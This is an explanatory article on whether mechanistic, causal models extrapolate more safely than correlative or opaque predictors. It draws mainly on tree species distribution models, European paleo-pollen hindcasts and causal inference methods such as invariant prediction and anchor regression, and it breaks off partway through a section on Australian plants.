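# Do mechanistic world models extrapolate more safely than opaque predictors?

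## What are mechanistic models and opaque predictors, and what is safe extrapolation?

A mechanistic model has parts that stand for causes in the system and equations that describe how those causes act. An opaque predictor is a model whose inner workings people cannot easily interpret, such as a large neural network. It may or may not have learned causes. Both can forecast well under familiar conditions. The dispute is over extrapolation, which means prediction outside the conditions in the data. Ecologists have argued about it for years because they must forecast where species will live in climates nobody has yet observed. AI researchers face a similar question about systems that plan and act.

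A Swiss forester restocking a hillside in the winter of 2026 has to choose trees for a climate that will change during their lifetimes. The summer was exceptionally hot and dry, and beech, the dominant tree of the Central Plateau, suffered badly. In ETH Zurich's *Harald Bugmann, how can we make our forests more resilient to drought* (2026), the forest ecologist Harald Bugmann warns that natural regeneration may not keep pace with the warming, so people need to decide now which species will suit the future. In *Getting forests ready for the future and protecting the climate*, the Swiss federal forest research institute WSL expects spruce to cope poorly in the lowlands and rates linden and maple as better adapted. A seedling planted this winter may stand for 60 to 100 years, so it has to survive the frosts of the 2020s as well as the heat of the 2090s. In *A climate-induced tree species bottleneck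 for forest management in Europe*, Wessely, Essl and colleagues modelled 69 tree species from 238,080 survey plots and found that, under a moderate warming scenario, an average square kilometre of Europe suits only 9.4 of them continuously through the century, 38% fewer than it suits today.

Experience will not settle which trees to choose, because the expected changes exceed the range of what forestry knows from practice and experiment, according to *Shaping future forests* (Gessler, Grünzweig and colleagues, 2026). Foresters also lean towards familiar trees. *Climate change experience, knowledge and management goals…* (Csilléry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 743 practitioners and researchers, and found that practitioners' adjusted preference was 85% for locally native species and 40% for non-European ones. Foresters therefore turn to models, and web apps for choosing trees already exist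 for Switzerland and Austria.

### Two ways to model where a species can live

The maps behind such apps come from species distribution models. *Species Distribution Models* (Elith and Leathwick, 2009) defines them as models that relate records of where a species occurs, or how abundant it is, to the environment at those places. It reserves the term for correlative models, which fit statistical relations between inputs and outcomes without stating what causes what. *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model* (Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues, 2020) also applies the term to process-based models. These are mechanistic models in ecology, built from processes such as growth, frost damage, reproduction or dispersal.

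To build a correlative model, the modeller collects points where the species grows, looks up the climate and soil at each, adds background points from across the region, and lets an algorithm find the function that best separates the two sets. Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Biological mechanisms are necessary to improve projections of species range shifts*, did this for five European trees with six inputs: the minimum temperature of the coldest month, total precipitation, the warmth accumulated above 5 °C from April to September, the early-summer balance of rain and evaporation, soil acidity, and the water the soil can hold. For a forecast, the modeller feeds in the climate of 2080 and reads off a new map. In a very simple version, a logistic regression, the probability of finding the species is

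p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT + cW))

where T is temperature, W is water, and a, b and c are whatever numbers fit the records best. Nothing in the formula explains why warmth matters. The value of b might reflect frost killing buds, or a competitor that does badly in warm places, or where nineteenth-century foresters happened to plant. Occurrence records carry all of these influences at once. That is why Higgins and colleagues place correlative models closer to the realized niche (where a species actually lives) and process-based models closer to the fundamental niche (where it could live if competitors and barriers were out of the way).

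A process-based model instead simulates the life of the organism. PHENOFIT, one of two such models that Van der Meersch and colleagues ran, simulates the dates on which an average adult tree opens its leaves, flowers, ripens its fruit and loses its leaves. It calculates how much frost and drought damage each organ at its current stage of development, then combines survival and reproduction into one fitness value. It needs daily weather data and about 30 parameters. TTR-SDM, the plant-growth model that Higgins and colleagues used, simulates a plant's growth under monthly conditions. Carbon gain rises with temperature to a plateau and then falls. It also rises with light and soil moisture up to a saturation point, and the most limiting of the three factors sets the rate. If temperature, light and moisture allow 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of the maximum, carbon gain is 0.3 of the maximum, and a better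 temperature doesn't change it. The modeller chooses the shapes of these responses before looking at any map of where the species occurs, so the model is less flexible than a correlative one.

In forward calibration, researchers measure a model's parameters directly, for instance by growing plants along an experimental temperature gradient and recording how fast they grow. In inverse calibration, they infer the parameters from the outcome the model is meant to predict, by searching for the growth curve that best reproduces the species' known range. Forward calibration brings in independent information, but it takes a lot of work per species. Higgins and colleagues, who had hundreds of species, used inverse calibration.

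Species distribution models do not divide cleanly into two kinds. In 2012 Carsten Dormann and ten co-authors proposed treating them as a continuum, with purely correlative models at one end and forward-calibrated process-based models at the other. Darren Kriticos and colleagues objected that three separate clusters would be more accurate, with fitted process-based models as their own class, combining the strengths of both ends. The same eleven authors replied in *Process, correlation and parameter fitting in species distribution models* (Schymanski, Dormann, Cabral and colleagues, 2013) that three categories leave too many borderline cases. For example, a hybrid model adds a dispersal process to a correlative suitability map. This may count the same barrier to dispersal twice, because the barrier had already shaped the records behind the map.

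Their sharper point is that a process-based model with parameters tuned to a species' range shares some of a correlative model's assumptions and weaknesses, and that its mechanistic look can create an illusion of predictive power. They quote two atmospheric scientists, Randall and Wielicki, who called calibration "bad empiricism with a bag over its head". They concede to Kriticos that one axis may be too few, and that it might be worth separating how far a model represents processes from how far it relies on distribution data. That concession seems right, and it matters for interpreting any comparison. If a process-based model predicts better, the reason may be its equations or its independent measurements.

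### Causal is not the same as readable

People often confuse whether a model represents causes with whether a person can interpret it. Some models have both properties, some have only one of the two, and some have neither.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Correlative | A regression with two climate coefficients | A random forest, which averages the votes of hundreds of decision trees |
| Causal | A growth equation in which the scarcest resource sets the rate | A neural network that has learned real causes in its weights |

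The regression is the easiest to misjudge because anyone can read its coefficients. A large coefficient for "minimum winter temperature" could reflect frost tolerance or an accident of where the species spread, and the formula would look the same either way, but readers will be tempted to assume frost tolerance. The opposite case, an opaque model that has learned causes, is harder to identify with confidence, because a network that has learned causes and one that has learned very good correlations may give identical answers on all the available data.

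Readability is also a matter of degree. CASTANEA, the second process-based model in the study by Van der Meersch and colleagues, simulates a tree's carbon and water cycles with about 80 parameters. A specialist can inspect every equation, but working out why the model gives a low value for beech on one hillside is much harder, and a forester could not do it at a glance.

### Three kinds of novelty

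Conditions are out of distribution when they fall outside the range of the data used to build a model, or combine in ways those data don't include. Transferability is how well a model keeps its accuracy in another place, at another time or under other conditions.

One form of extrapolation is making predictions for input values outside the range of the data. In *The Forest After Tomorrow*, Heubel, Rammig and Buras (2025) first used an ensemble of correlative models to predict where European trees could grow. The ensemble placed several species, notably Norway spruce, in future climates with higher mean annual temperatures than any in their historic ranges. The researchers judged this unrealistic because spruce is already declining in Central Europe, so they switched to a method that cannot place a species outside its historic climate range.

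Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. Suppose the records come from cool, wet mountains and hot, dry coasts. A hot, wet valley has a temperature found on the coasts and rainfall found in the mountains, but no tree in the data grew in hot, wet conditions. The moss study *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum* mapped both kinds of novelty across Europe with a tool that accounts for how climate variables vary together. The new combinations had a negligible effect in that study.

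Third, the mechanism itself may change. Gessler and colleagues note that bark beetles can raise more generations a year in a warmer climate, which puts more pressure on host trees. A dry summer that spruce would once have survived may then kill it, so a model that learned the old link between drought and death will be wrong even when the drought is no different from past ones. Whether this counts as a changed mechanism depends on what the model contains, because a model that simulates beetles would treat a longer breeding season as a new input value.

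Researchers measure the first two kinds with a dissimilarity index, which shows how far new conditions are from those in the fitting data. Van der Meersch and colleagues treat each period's climate as a cloud in a space of climate variables. They calculate the Sørensen similarity of two clouds, which is twice their shared volume divided by the sum of their volumes, and subtract it from one. If two clouds of 100 units each share 60 units, the similarity is 120/200, or 0.6, and the dissimilarity is 0.4. By this measure, the typical climates projected for the 21st century are no further from the 20th century's than some climates of the past 12,000 years. This makes it informative to run a hindcast, which is a prediction of the past checked against records not used in the fitting, in this case fossil pollen. The index compares only climate variables, so it can be zero even when a mechanism has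 changed.

### What "safer" could mean

"Safer" is vaguer than "more accurate". The claim that mechanistic models extrapolate more safely could mean any of four things, each of which can be tested.

In the simplest sense, a model extrapolates safely if its error grows slowly as conditions become less familiar. Every model loses some accuracy in an unfamiliar climate, but some lose it gradually and others suddenly. To tell which, researchers need to test a model at several levels of dissimilarity, because a test in one new place doesn't show how quickly error grows.

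Errors can also fall in the less harmful direction. A forester who plants spruce because a map wrongly shows it thriving in 2090 loses a stand after decades of growth, which is worse than passing over a species that would have done well. The evidence on whether distribution models tend to make the milder error is mixed. *High productivity of tree species planted outside their current geographic range indicates large regions of unrealized niche space* reports that western larch and ponderosa pine grew fast even at sites outside their modelled range, so those models were too cautious. The spruce projections that Heubel and colleagues discarded were too optimistic. Wessely and colleagues expect both biases in their own maps, because a species with a small natural range probably tolerates more than its records show, while some of the surveyed trees already stand in climates that no longer suit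 them. Which error is more harmful depends on the decision. For an official deciding whether to let a potentially invasive plant into the country, the worse error is a map that shows too little suitable land.

A third meaning is that the model signals when it is out of its range. Ecologists usually add a separate check for this. A common one, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), compares each input at a location with the range of that input in the fitting data and turns negative if even one falls outside. *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change*, on the Chinese mitten crab, uses MESS and also maps which variable differs most from the fitting data at each point. The check works for any model with a short list of named inputs, mechanistic or not. But because it takes the inputs one at a time, it gives no warning for the hot, wet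 valley or for a drought with more beetles.

Finally, people may be able to find the fault and correct it. *Unveiling the Potential Distribution of the Highly Threatened Madeira Pipistrelle (Pipistrellus maderensis)* describes a model that scored excellently but mapped the bat across all of Madeira, including places where it is known not to live. The researchers caught the error because they knew the island. Nobody knows the forests of 2090 that well, so a forester's advisers would have to look for faults inside the model. With PHENOFIT, they could compare the simulated date of leaf opening with the date real buds open this April. A random forest has no such intermediate quantity to check.

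These properties can come apart. A model might degrade gently and give no warning, or be easy to repair and wrong often.

### How researchers score a forecast

Four measures appear repeatedly in the evidence. Suppose a tree species grows at 50 surveyed places, and a model marks 40 of them as suitable, along with 20 places where the species is absent.

Sensitivity is the share of true presences that the model correctly predicts, here 40/50 or 0.8. The 20 false alarms don't affect it, so a model that predicts presence across the entire continent gets a perfect score of 1. A high sensitivity therefore means little without checking how much of the map the model marks as presence.

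The Sørensen index, which has the same formula here as for climates, does count false alarms. It is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses, which gives 80/(80 + 20 + 10), or about 0.73.

AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen presence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absence. If two presences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two absences score 0.6 and 0.1, the presence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures only how well the model ranks presences above absences, and it depends heavily on which absences are in the test. The Madeira bat model had an AUC above 0.9.

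Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, and it suits quantities such as temperature or river flow. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give the square root of 6, or about 2.4 degrees. This is more than their plain average of 2 because squaring gives the large error more weight.

### World models in AI

In AI, a world model is the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. An explicit world model consists of equations, code or a causal graph that people can inspect, such as the rules of chess in a chess program. An implicit world model is encoded in learned weights, as when a robot's neural network predicts the next camera image from the current one and a motor command. This distinction closely but not exactly matches the one in ecology between mechanistic and correlative models, because an explicit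 world model can still be correlative and an implicit one may have captured real causes.

Using predictions to choose actions adds a risk. A planner searches many possible actions for the one its world model rates highest, and that action may rank first because the model overrates it. Researchers call this model exploitation. The forester who scans 69 species maps for the best score in 2090 runs a mild version of the same risk, because a longer list makes it more likely that an overrated species ranks first.

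## Why should a model of causes hold up outside its data?

A model of causes is usually expected to hold up outside its data because causes, unlike correlations, do not depend on local circumstances. For example, tree growth may fall with temperature in the records only because the hot places happen to be dry, but trees that need water will need it anywhere. This argument relies on four premises, each of which can be false. An invented example with simple numbers shows how the argument works and how it can fail.

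Suppose a tree's yearly growth y is twice the water W it gets, so y = 2W, and temperature T has no effect. In the places with records, T runs from 4 to 14 and hotter places are drier, with W = 10 − 0.5T. Substituting gives y = 20 − T, so a modeller can fit growth perfectly from temperature alone. At T = 12, the recorded sites have W = 4, and both formulas give growth of 8.

Now the climate becomes wetter, and a site with T = 12 has W = 8. True growth is 16, as the causal model, y = 2W, predicts. The correlative model, y = 20 − T, still predicts 8 because the temperature has not changed. More data from the old climate would not have exposed the problem, since the wrong formula fits those data exactly.

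Statisticians describe the difference with structural equations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a structural equation model as a set of background factors with a probability distribution, a set of observable variables, and a function for each variable that determines its value from its causes. For the trees, the functions are

T = u₁

W = 10 − 0.5T + u₂

y = 2W + u₃

where the u terms stand for everything outside the model. An intervention, written do(W = 8), deletes the equation for W, puts W = 8 in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The growth equation therefore survives. The formula y = 20 − T does not appear among the equations at all. It is a conditional expectation, the average growth among sites with a given temperature, and it depends on the second and third equations together. When the link between water and temperature changes, the conditional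 expectation shifts, even though every tree responds to water exactly as before.

For the causal model to be right in the new climate, four things must be true:

1. The mechanism stays the same there, so a unit of water still produces two units of growth.
2. The model includes every mechanism that matters there.
3. The evidence pins down the parameters, in this case the number 2.
4. The modeller knows the inputs there, in this case the amount of water.

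### When the mechanism changes

If trees in the wetter climate become less efficient and grow only 1.5 units per unit of water, true growth is 12. The causal model predicts 16 and the correlative model predicts 8, so both are off by 4.

Leaves release more carbon dioxide through respiration when they are warm, and a modeller can measure that response carefully and write it into an equation. In *Boreal and temperate trees show strong acclimation of respiration to warming* (Reich, Sendall and colleagues, 2016), researchers warmed trees of ten North American species by 3.4 °C for three to five years. Leaf respiration rose by an average of 5%, compared with the 23% expected without acclimation, according to Feedstuffs' *Plants' ability to adapt contrasts with climate change concern*. A model that fixed the unwarmed trees' response in its equations would have predicted more than four times the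 actual increase. As with the bark beetles, a model that included acclimation as a process would avoid this error.

One method for finding which relations stay fixed is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It needs data from several environments, such as different regions or experiments. If a set of inputs contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome's distribution given those inputs should be the same in every environment, provided that nothing has intervened on the outcome itself. The method fits a regression on every subset of inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the error variance match across environments. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

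With tree records from a single climate, there is nothing to compare, so every subset of inputs passes, including the empty one, and the method identifies no causes. Adding irrigated plots, where water no longer follows temperature, makes a comparison possible. Temperature alone fails because 20 − T underpredicts growth in those plots. The empty subset also fails because growth is higher there. Water alone passes, as does water with temperature, so the method identifies water, the only input they share, as a cause.

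If the tests have a 5% error rate, the method guarantees that at least 95% of the time its list contains only direct causes, although it may leave some out. Peters and colleagues also prove that in a linear model without hidden causes, one intervention on the right variable can be enough to identify every direct cause. The guarantee depends on the growth equation staying the same across environments, and it covers only the environments in the data. If every plot is cooler than 15 degrees, the method will correctly pick out water but won't show what happens to trees at 18.

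### A missing heat term

Suppose heat cuts growth by 3 for every degree above 15. The records stop at 14, so they don't show this effect. At a site with T = 18 and W = 8, true growth is 16 − 9 = 7. The causal model without a heat term predicts 16 and the correlative model predicts 2, so the causal model has the larger error, 9 compared with 5.

The correlative model predicts better here by luck, because its downward slope came from dry sites and happens to point the same way as heat damage. The causal model's error is not bad luck in the same sense. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that leaving a variable out of a structural equation is a claim about the world. Leaving T out of the growth equation means that temperature makes no difference to growth as long as water stays constant, which was true up to 14 degrees but false at 18.

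A wrong mechanism can also distort the parts of a model that are right. *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling* (2025) fitted two versions of a forest model to the same long-term plot, one with a fixed growth equation and one that learned the equation's shape during calibration. Both simulated forests resembled the real one, but for one group of short-lived trees the two versions gave opposite effects on mortality. The study attributes this to the rigid growth equation. Calibration had shifted the error in growth into the mortality parameters, where it was not visible from the fit.

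### Many parameter sets, one fit

Suppose the modeller has both temperature and water for every recorded site. The formulas y = 2W and y = 20 − T both fit the records perfectly, and so does their average, y = 10 − 0.5T + W. At the wetter site, where T = 12 and W = 8, the three formulas predict 16, 8 and 12, and the records give no reason to prefer one.

Different parameter sets or model structures can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions outside it. This is called equifinality. The hydrologist Keith Beven brought the term into environmental modelling from geomorphology, where it means that similar landforms can result from different processes and histories. Beven (2005) argues in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that modellers should expect equifinality, and that even a mathematically perfect model would have this problem as long as its inputs and the observations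 contain errors.

Pearl and Bareinboim define a related idea, identifiability. A causal question is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and imply the same distribution of data also give the same answer. The question "How much would a tree grow at T = 12 and W = 8?" is not identifiable. It becomes identifiable if we assume that temperature has no direct effect, but that assumption has to come from outside the records, for instance from a greenhouse experiment.

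Equifinality creates a conflict between two of the premises. To include every mechanism that matters, the modeller adds processes, each with new parameters. Beven notes that modellers often calibrate these parameters without collecting any new data to determine them. *Combining Observations and Models*, a review of a framework for fitting ecosystem models to observations, warns that this raises the uncertainty of the parameters and may make forecasts worse. A model with frost, heat and beetles is more realistic than y = 2W, but it can also fit the records for the wrong reasons in many more ways.

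More data of a similar kind may not help identify a model's true parameters. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) tried to recover a climate model's known parameter values from its output. The best-fitting runs had cloud and radiation fields close to the target, but their parameters were still far from the true ones. Adding data on changes over time and the full vertical structure of the atmosphere left the range of well-fitting parameter sets about as broad, and larger ensembles of runs made no difference.

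Measuring a different quantity can greatly improve a model's extrapolation. In many trees, buds need cold to end their winter dormancy and then warmth to open, but researchers usually record only the date of opening. Suppose one model has dormancy ending on day 20 of the year and the bud taking another 40 days to open, while a second has dormancy ending on day 40 and the bud taking another 20. Both predict opening on day 60. If a warmer spring halves the time from dormancy to opening, the first model predicts day 40 and the second day 50. In *Can phenological models predict tree phenology accurately in the future*, Chuine and colleagues (2016) found large discrepancies of this kind between models calibrated with and without dormancy dates. The discrepancies grew with mean annual temperature and were greatest after 2050 in the southernmost regions, where foresters would most want the forecast.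 Dates for the end of dormancy would reduce these discrepancies, but they are scarce.

The same ambiguity affects models of water. Total evapotranspiration is the sum of transpiration from plants, evaporation from soil and evaporation from wet leaves. A model fitted only to the total can divide it among the three in many ways, as *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) illustrates. How the model divides the total may matter little until trees are cut down, which reduces transpiration and evaporation from leaves.

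Poorly determined parameters do not always spoil a forecast. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of heart-cell models, notes that a prediction may be insensitive to the parameters that the data leave open. In the tree example, all three formulas agree at any site where water still follows temperature as it used to. But the damage can be substantial. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026), on hydrological models, cites a 2016 finding that around 40% of failures to extrapolate to unseen climates came from choosing the wrong parameter set during calibration, and so apparently did not call for better equations.

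Beven's remedy is to keep every parameter set that fits acceptably and report the spread of their predictions. For the wetter site, a modeller who kept all the mixtures of the two formulas would forecast growth of 8 to 16. This range represents the uncertainty better than a single number would, but it may not be much use to a forester.

### Knowing the inputs

A causal model of growth needs a forecast of water as an input. Suppose the forester has a good temperature forecast but no rainfall forecast, and estimates water from the old relation W = 10 − 0.5T. At T = 12 this gives W = 4 and growth of 8, the same as the correlative model's prediction. The growth equation is still correct, but the prediction again depends on the old correlation, because the water input was estimated from it.

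Even a measured input may not be the quantity the model uses. In Beven's example, a model may treat soil moisture as an average over several metres of ground, while a field team may measure it in a small sample from one point.

Pearl and Bareinboim turn the question of what a modeller needs to know about a new place into a formal theory of transportability. They ask when researchers can carry a causal effect from the population they experimented on to one they can only observe. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

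P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z age, the sum runs over all ages, and the star marks New York. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population figures. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the average effect there is 16 points. If half of New Yorkers are, it is 20. Without the New York age figures there is no prediction, however good the trial was.

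Next they replace age with language proficiency, which has no effect on the outcome but varies with age. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if New Yorkers differ in proficiency only because they learn the language earlier, but it needs adjusting if they differ because they are older. When nobody has recorded age, the data fit both explanations, so the researchers can't determine from statistics alone which formula to use.

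Their solution is to draw the causal graph and add a marker wherever a mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. A set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, then determines whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population. If every variable is marked, the experiment contributes nothing. Placing the markers requires scientific knowledge, so the theory cannot establish whether beech will respond to drought in 2090 as it does today. But a forester's advisers who use it have to write that assumption down, where others can dispute it. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that many researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

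### The price of stability

A causal model can be the worse predictor even when it is correct. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show this with a small system in which a hidden factor H affects both an input X and an outcome Y:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A is either 1 or −1 and might indicate which of two batches an observation belongs to. The hidden factor and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one, so the causal slope is 1. Ordinary regression gives a slope of about 1.67 because a high X is also a sign of a high H. This association improves predictions under familiar conditions and misleads only when something changes X without changing H.

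Anchor regression looks for a compromise. It uses a variable such as A, the anchor, that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary. It splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, and chooses the slope b that minimises

(mean squared remainder) + γ × (mean squared part explained by the anchor)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on errors that differ between batches, and in this system the slope approaches the causal one. With γ = 5 it is about 1.29. Working through the equations for a fixed shift in X gives these mean squared errors:

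| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

The causal slope has the same error however far conditions shift, so it is the worst choice when there is no shift and by far the best when the shift is large. Anchor regression sacrifices some accuracy in familiar conditions to limit the error under shifts up to a chosen size. With γ = 5, its slope has the smallest worst-case error for shifts in X of up to about 2.24. Under larger shifts its error keeps growing, but more slowly than ordinary regression's. The value of causal structure therefore depends on how far conditions will shift, which a forester planning for 2090 knows only roughly.

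How well a causal model holds up also depends on which variable shifts. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden factor instead of X, and the causal slope does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift. This time the correlative model's advantage is more than luck, because X moves with the hidden factor and so carries information about it that the causal slope ignores. A shift in an unmeasured soil property that affects both a tree's water supply and its growth could produce the same result.

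### What ecologists made of the argument

Ecologists had much the same debate in less formal terms. Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Outstanding challenges in the transferability of ecological models*, listed twelve obstacles to using a model in a new setting and complained that researchers lacked a widely applicable way to measure transferability. Radchuk, Kramer-Schadt and Grimm (2019) replied in *Transferability of Mechanistic Ecological Models Is About Emergence* that the review had mostly overlooked mechanistic models. They distinguish rates that a modeller imposes from rates that emerge. A death rate estimated from marked and recaptured birds is imposed, and it reflects the conditions in which those birds lived. They cite a model of shorebirds in winter in which extrapolating such a rate was highly misleading. If the model instead simulates how each bird finds food and spends energy,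 deaths emerge from the simulation and can change when the food supply does. In effect, they propose looking for a deeper level at which the mechanism stays the same. They acknowledge that transfers of mechanistic models have had mixed success so far.

In a reply from the review's side, *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues (2019) strongly agree that better prediction in novel conditions requires a mechanistic understanding of nature, but they do not conclude that ecologists should generally switch to mechanistic models. Such models need so much data that researchers have succeeded in building them only for charismatic, well-studied or economically valuable species. Borrowing parameters from a related species saves work but adds unverified assumptions, and seemingly trivial changes in parameters or starting conditions can bias the results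 badly. Like correlative models, mechanistic models can be misspecified, and different versions can fit the same data equally well (equifinality). Ecologists also disagree about what counts as a first principle, so one researcher may see a basic mechanism where another sees a description of a pattern.

Bouchet and colleagues added that there had been few rigorous tests in climates without a modern counterpart. Van der Meersch and colleagues have since begun such tests using fossil pollen. For the near term, Bouchet and colleagues recommended correlative models grounded in well-established mechanisms. This is a sensible compromise, and the tree example shows where it works and where it fails. A modeller who knows that trees respond to water would fit growth to W and drop T, and would correctly predict 16 for the wetter site without writing any process equations. But the same model would predict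 16 for the site at 18 degrees, where the tree grows 7.

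## Have process-based models predicted better in new climates and on new continents?

Process-based models predicted better than correlative ones in three large tests, though not in every variant or under all conditions. The tests covered European trees over the past 12,000 years, Australian plants on other continents, and a fish off the US east coast over one decade. For the trees and plants, the two kinds of model did about equally well in fairly familiar conditions, but the correlative models fell behind as conditions became less familiar. The reason is less clear, because process-based models represent causes but are also less flexible than most correlative models, and either property could explain the results.

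### European trees since the last ice age

*Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models against pollen preserved in lakes and bogs as trees spread back across Europe after the ice age. The researchers calibrated each model on modern data, ran it on the climate of the past 12,000 years, and compared its maps with the pollen at 500-year intervals. They tested the models on beech, silver fir, holm oak and two deciduous oaks, which they scored as one.

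Five of the nine models were correlative, and all five used the same four climate and two soil inputs. The first was a logistic regression with a penalty that drops inputs of little use. The second was a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each input. The third was boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth was a random forest, and the fifth was MaxEnt, the most widely used program in the field.

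The other four were the process-based models PHENOFIT and CASTANEA, in two versions each. PHENOFIT tracks the stage each organ has reached, so it can reflect that a frosty night in April may do little to a closed bud but kill a young leaf. If warmer springs bring the leaves out earlier, PHENOFIT can predict more frost damage in a warmer climate, which a correlative model cannot do if its only measure of frost is the minimum temperature of the coldest month. CASTANEA simulates the carbon and water cycles, including photosynthesis, respiration, transpiration and the opening of pores in the leaves. The researchers measured how suitable a place is by PHENOFIT's fitness value and CASTANEA's net primary production, which is the carbon a tree fixes minus the carbon it respires.

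For the expert versions of the process-based models, the researchers measured parameters directly, took them from the literature or calibrated them on observations of the process itself, such as the dates when buds open. For the fitted versions, they instead used inverse calibration on each species' present range. This design can separate the effect of the equations from that of independent measurements. Fitted process-based models and correlative models are both fitted to the species' range, so differences between them point to the equations. Differences between the expert and fitted versions point to calibration, because those versions share the same equations.

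Trees may not have reached every place that suits them, so the researchers attached the same migration model to all nine models. It divides Europe into cells 500 metres wide. Each year, trees in an occupied cell can colonise suitable cells nearby, and there is a 1% chance of a long-distance jump. Each simulation began 12,000 years ago with trees in the places its model rated as suitable at that time, or 250 years later if there were none. The researchers updated the suitability map for the new climate every 250 simulated years.

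They scored the results with the Sørensen index, which counts both misses and false alarms, and then measured how steeply the score fell as the climate became less like that of the 20th century:

| Type of model | Slope of accuracy against dissimilarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlative | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.91 |
| Process-based, fitted | −6.07 | −8.62 to −3.55 |
| Process-based, expert | −4.44 | −7.07 to −1.77 |

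These slopes are on a log-odds scale. If all three types of model score 0.6 in some climate and dissimilarity then rises by 0.1, the correlative score falls to about 0.33, the fitted process-based score to 0.45 and the expert process-based score to 0.49. The correlative models get worse fastest, which is good evidence that process-based models are safer in the sense that their error grows more slowly.

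Van der Meersch and colleagues found that both versions of the process-based models clearly outperformed the correlative models for the period before 8,200 years ago. For the past 8,200 years, they found no significant difference between the correlative models and either process-based version, even though the correlative models fit today's ranges more closely.

Calibration mattered less than the equations. The fitted versions beat the expert ones in the later period and tied with them in the earlier one. Dormann, Schymanski and their co-authors had warned that tuning a process-based model to a species' range would give it some of a correlative model's weaknesses. That may have happened here, since the fitted slope is slightly steeper than the expert one, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The fitted versions kept most of their robustness, which is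 encouraging for foresters because inverse calibration needs far fewer measurements per species.

### How much depends on the starting point

The result depends heavily on the few centuries with the most unfamiliar climate, for which Van der Meersch and colleagues could not check the models' maps against pollen. They could only observe what followed from those maps. Between 12,000 and 11,750 years ago, the climate's dissimilarity from the 20th century was about 0.45 to 0.55, close to what climate models project for the end of this century. It then dropped quickly as the climate warmed, and from 11,500 years ago onwards it ranged from 0.29 down to 0.08.

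Some models did not place holm oak in southern Spain at the start of the simulation, so the simulated trees lacked an important migration route. Thousands of years later, they were still missing from vast areas where the pollen shows holm oak. When the researchers started every simulation 11,500 years ago or later, which kept dissimilarity below 0.3, the correlative and process-based models predicted the pollen about equally well.

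The favourable interpretation of this result is that placing the first trees correctly is a prediction in a very unfamiliar climate, and the process-based models were better at it. The later pollen confirms this indirectly. The less favourable interpretation is that a few early hits and misses, carried forward by the migration model, decided most of the comparison. A simulation that begins with too few trees will also score worst in the first few thousand years, before the trees have had time to spread. The climate was least familiar in those years, so part of the steep correlative slope may reflect this delay.

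Both interpretations seem partly right. The test supports the claim that process-based models locate trees better at a dissimilarity of around 0.5, but it has far fewer independent observations than 12,000 years of pollen might suggest. Results also varied by species. The correlative models' performance fell much faster than the others' for deciduous oaks, but all types declined at a similar rate for beech. Every type predicted holm oak poorly, and the correlative models failed to place it along the Atlantic coast.

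All nine models also failed to get deciduous oaks into Britain before the rising sea cut it off from the continent. Perhaps jays or people carried acorns further than the migration model allows, or the oaks arrived through a single unlikely event. Or every model may have started its oaks too far south. More realistic physiology would help only with the last of these.

For the Swiss forester, the thresholds are more useful than the overall ranking. The climate dissimilarity expected in the second quarter of this century is about the same as that of 11,500 years ago, for which the type of model made little difference. The heat of the 2090s is in the range where process-based models seem to have done better. A correlative map may therefore be good enough for a seedling's first decades but a poor guide later. Van der Meersch and colleagues recommend correlative models as a reliable option when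 the climate changes moderately.

The hindcast is an imperfect test of how well the models will forecast, though. It began in the least familiar climate, with great uncertainty about where the trees were, and moved towards conditions like today's. A forecast starts from well-known ranges and moves into less familiar climates, so errors in the starting map will matter less, but errors in the response to climate will have decades to build up.

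### Australian plants on other continents

Models can also be tested on introduced plants. Botanists have thoroughly recorded where acacias and eucalypts grow in Australia, and people have taken hundreds of these species abroad. A model built on the Australian records can therefore be used to predict where a species grows in Africa, Europe or the Americas. Higgins and colleagues did this with MaxEnt and with their plant-growth model, TTR-SDM. They fitted both to 664 species, but only 46 had enough records abroad for a test.

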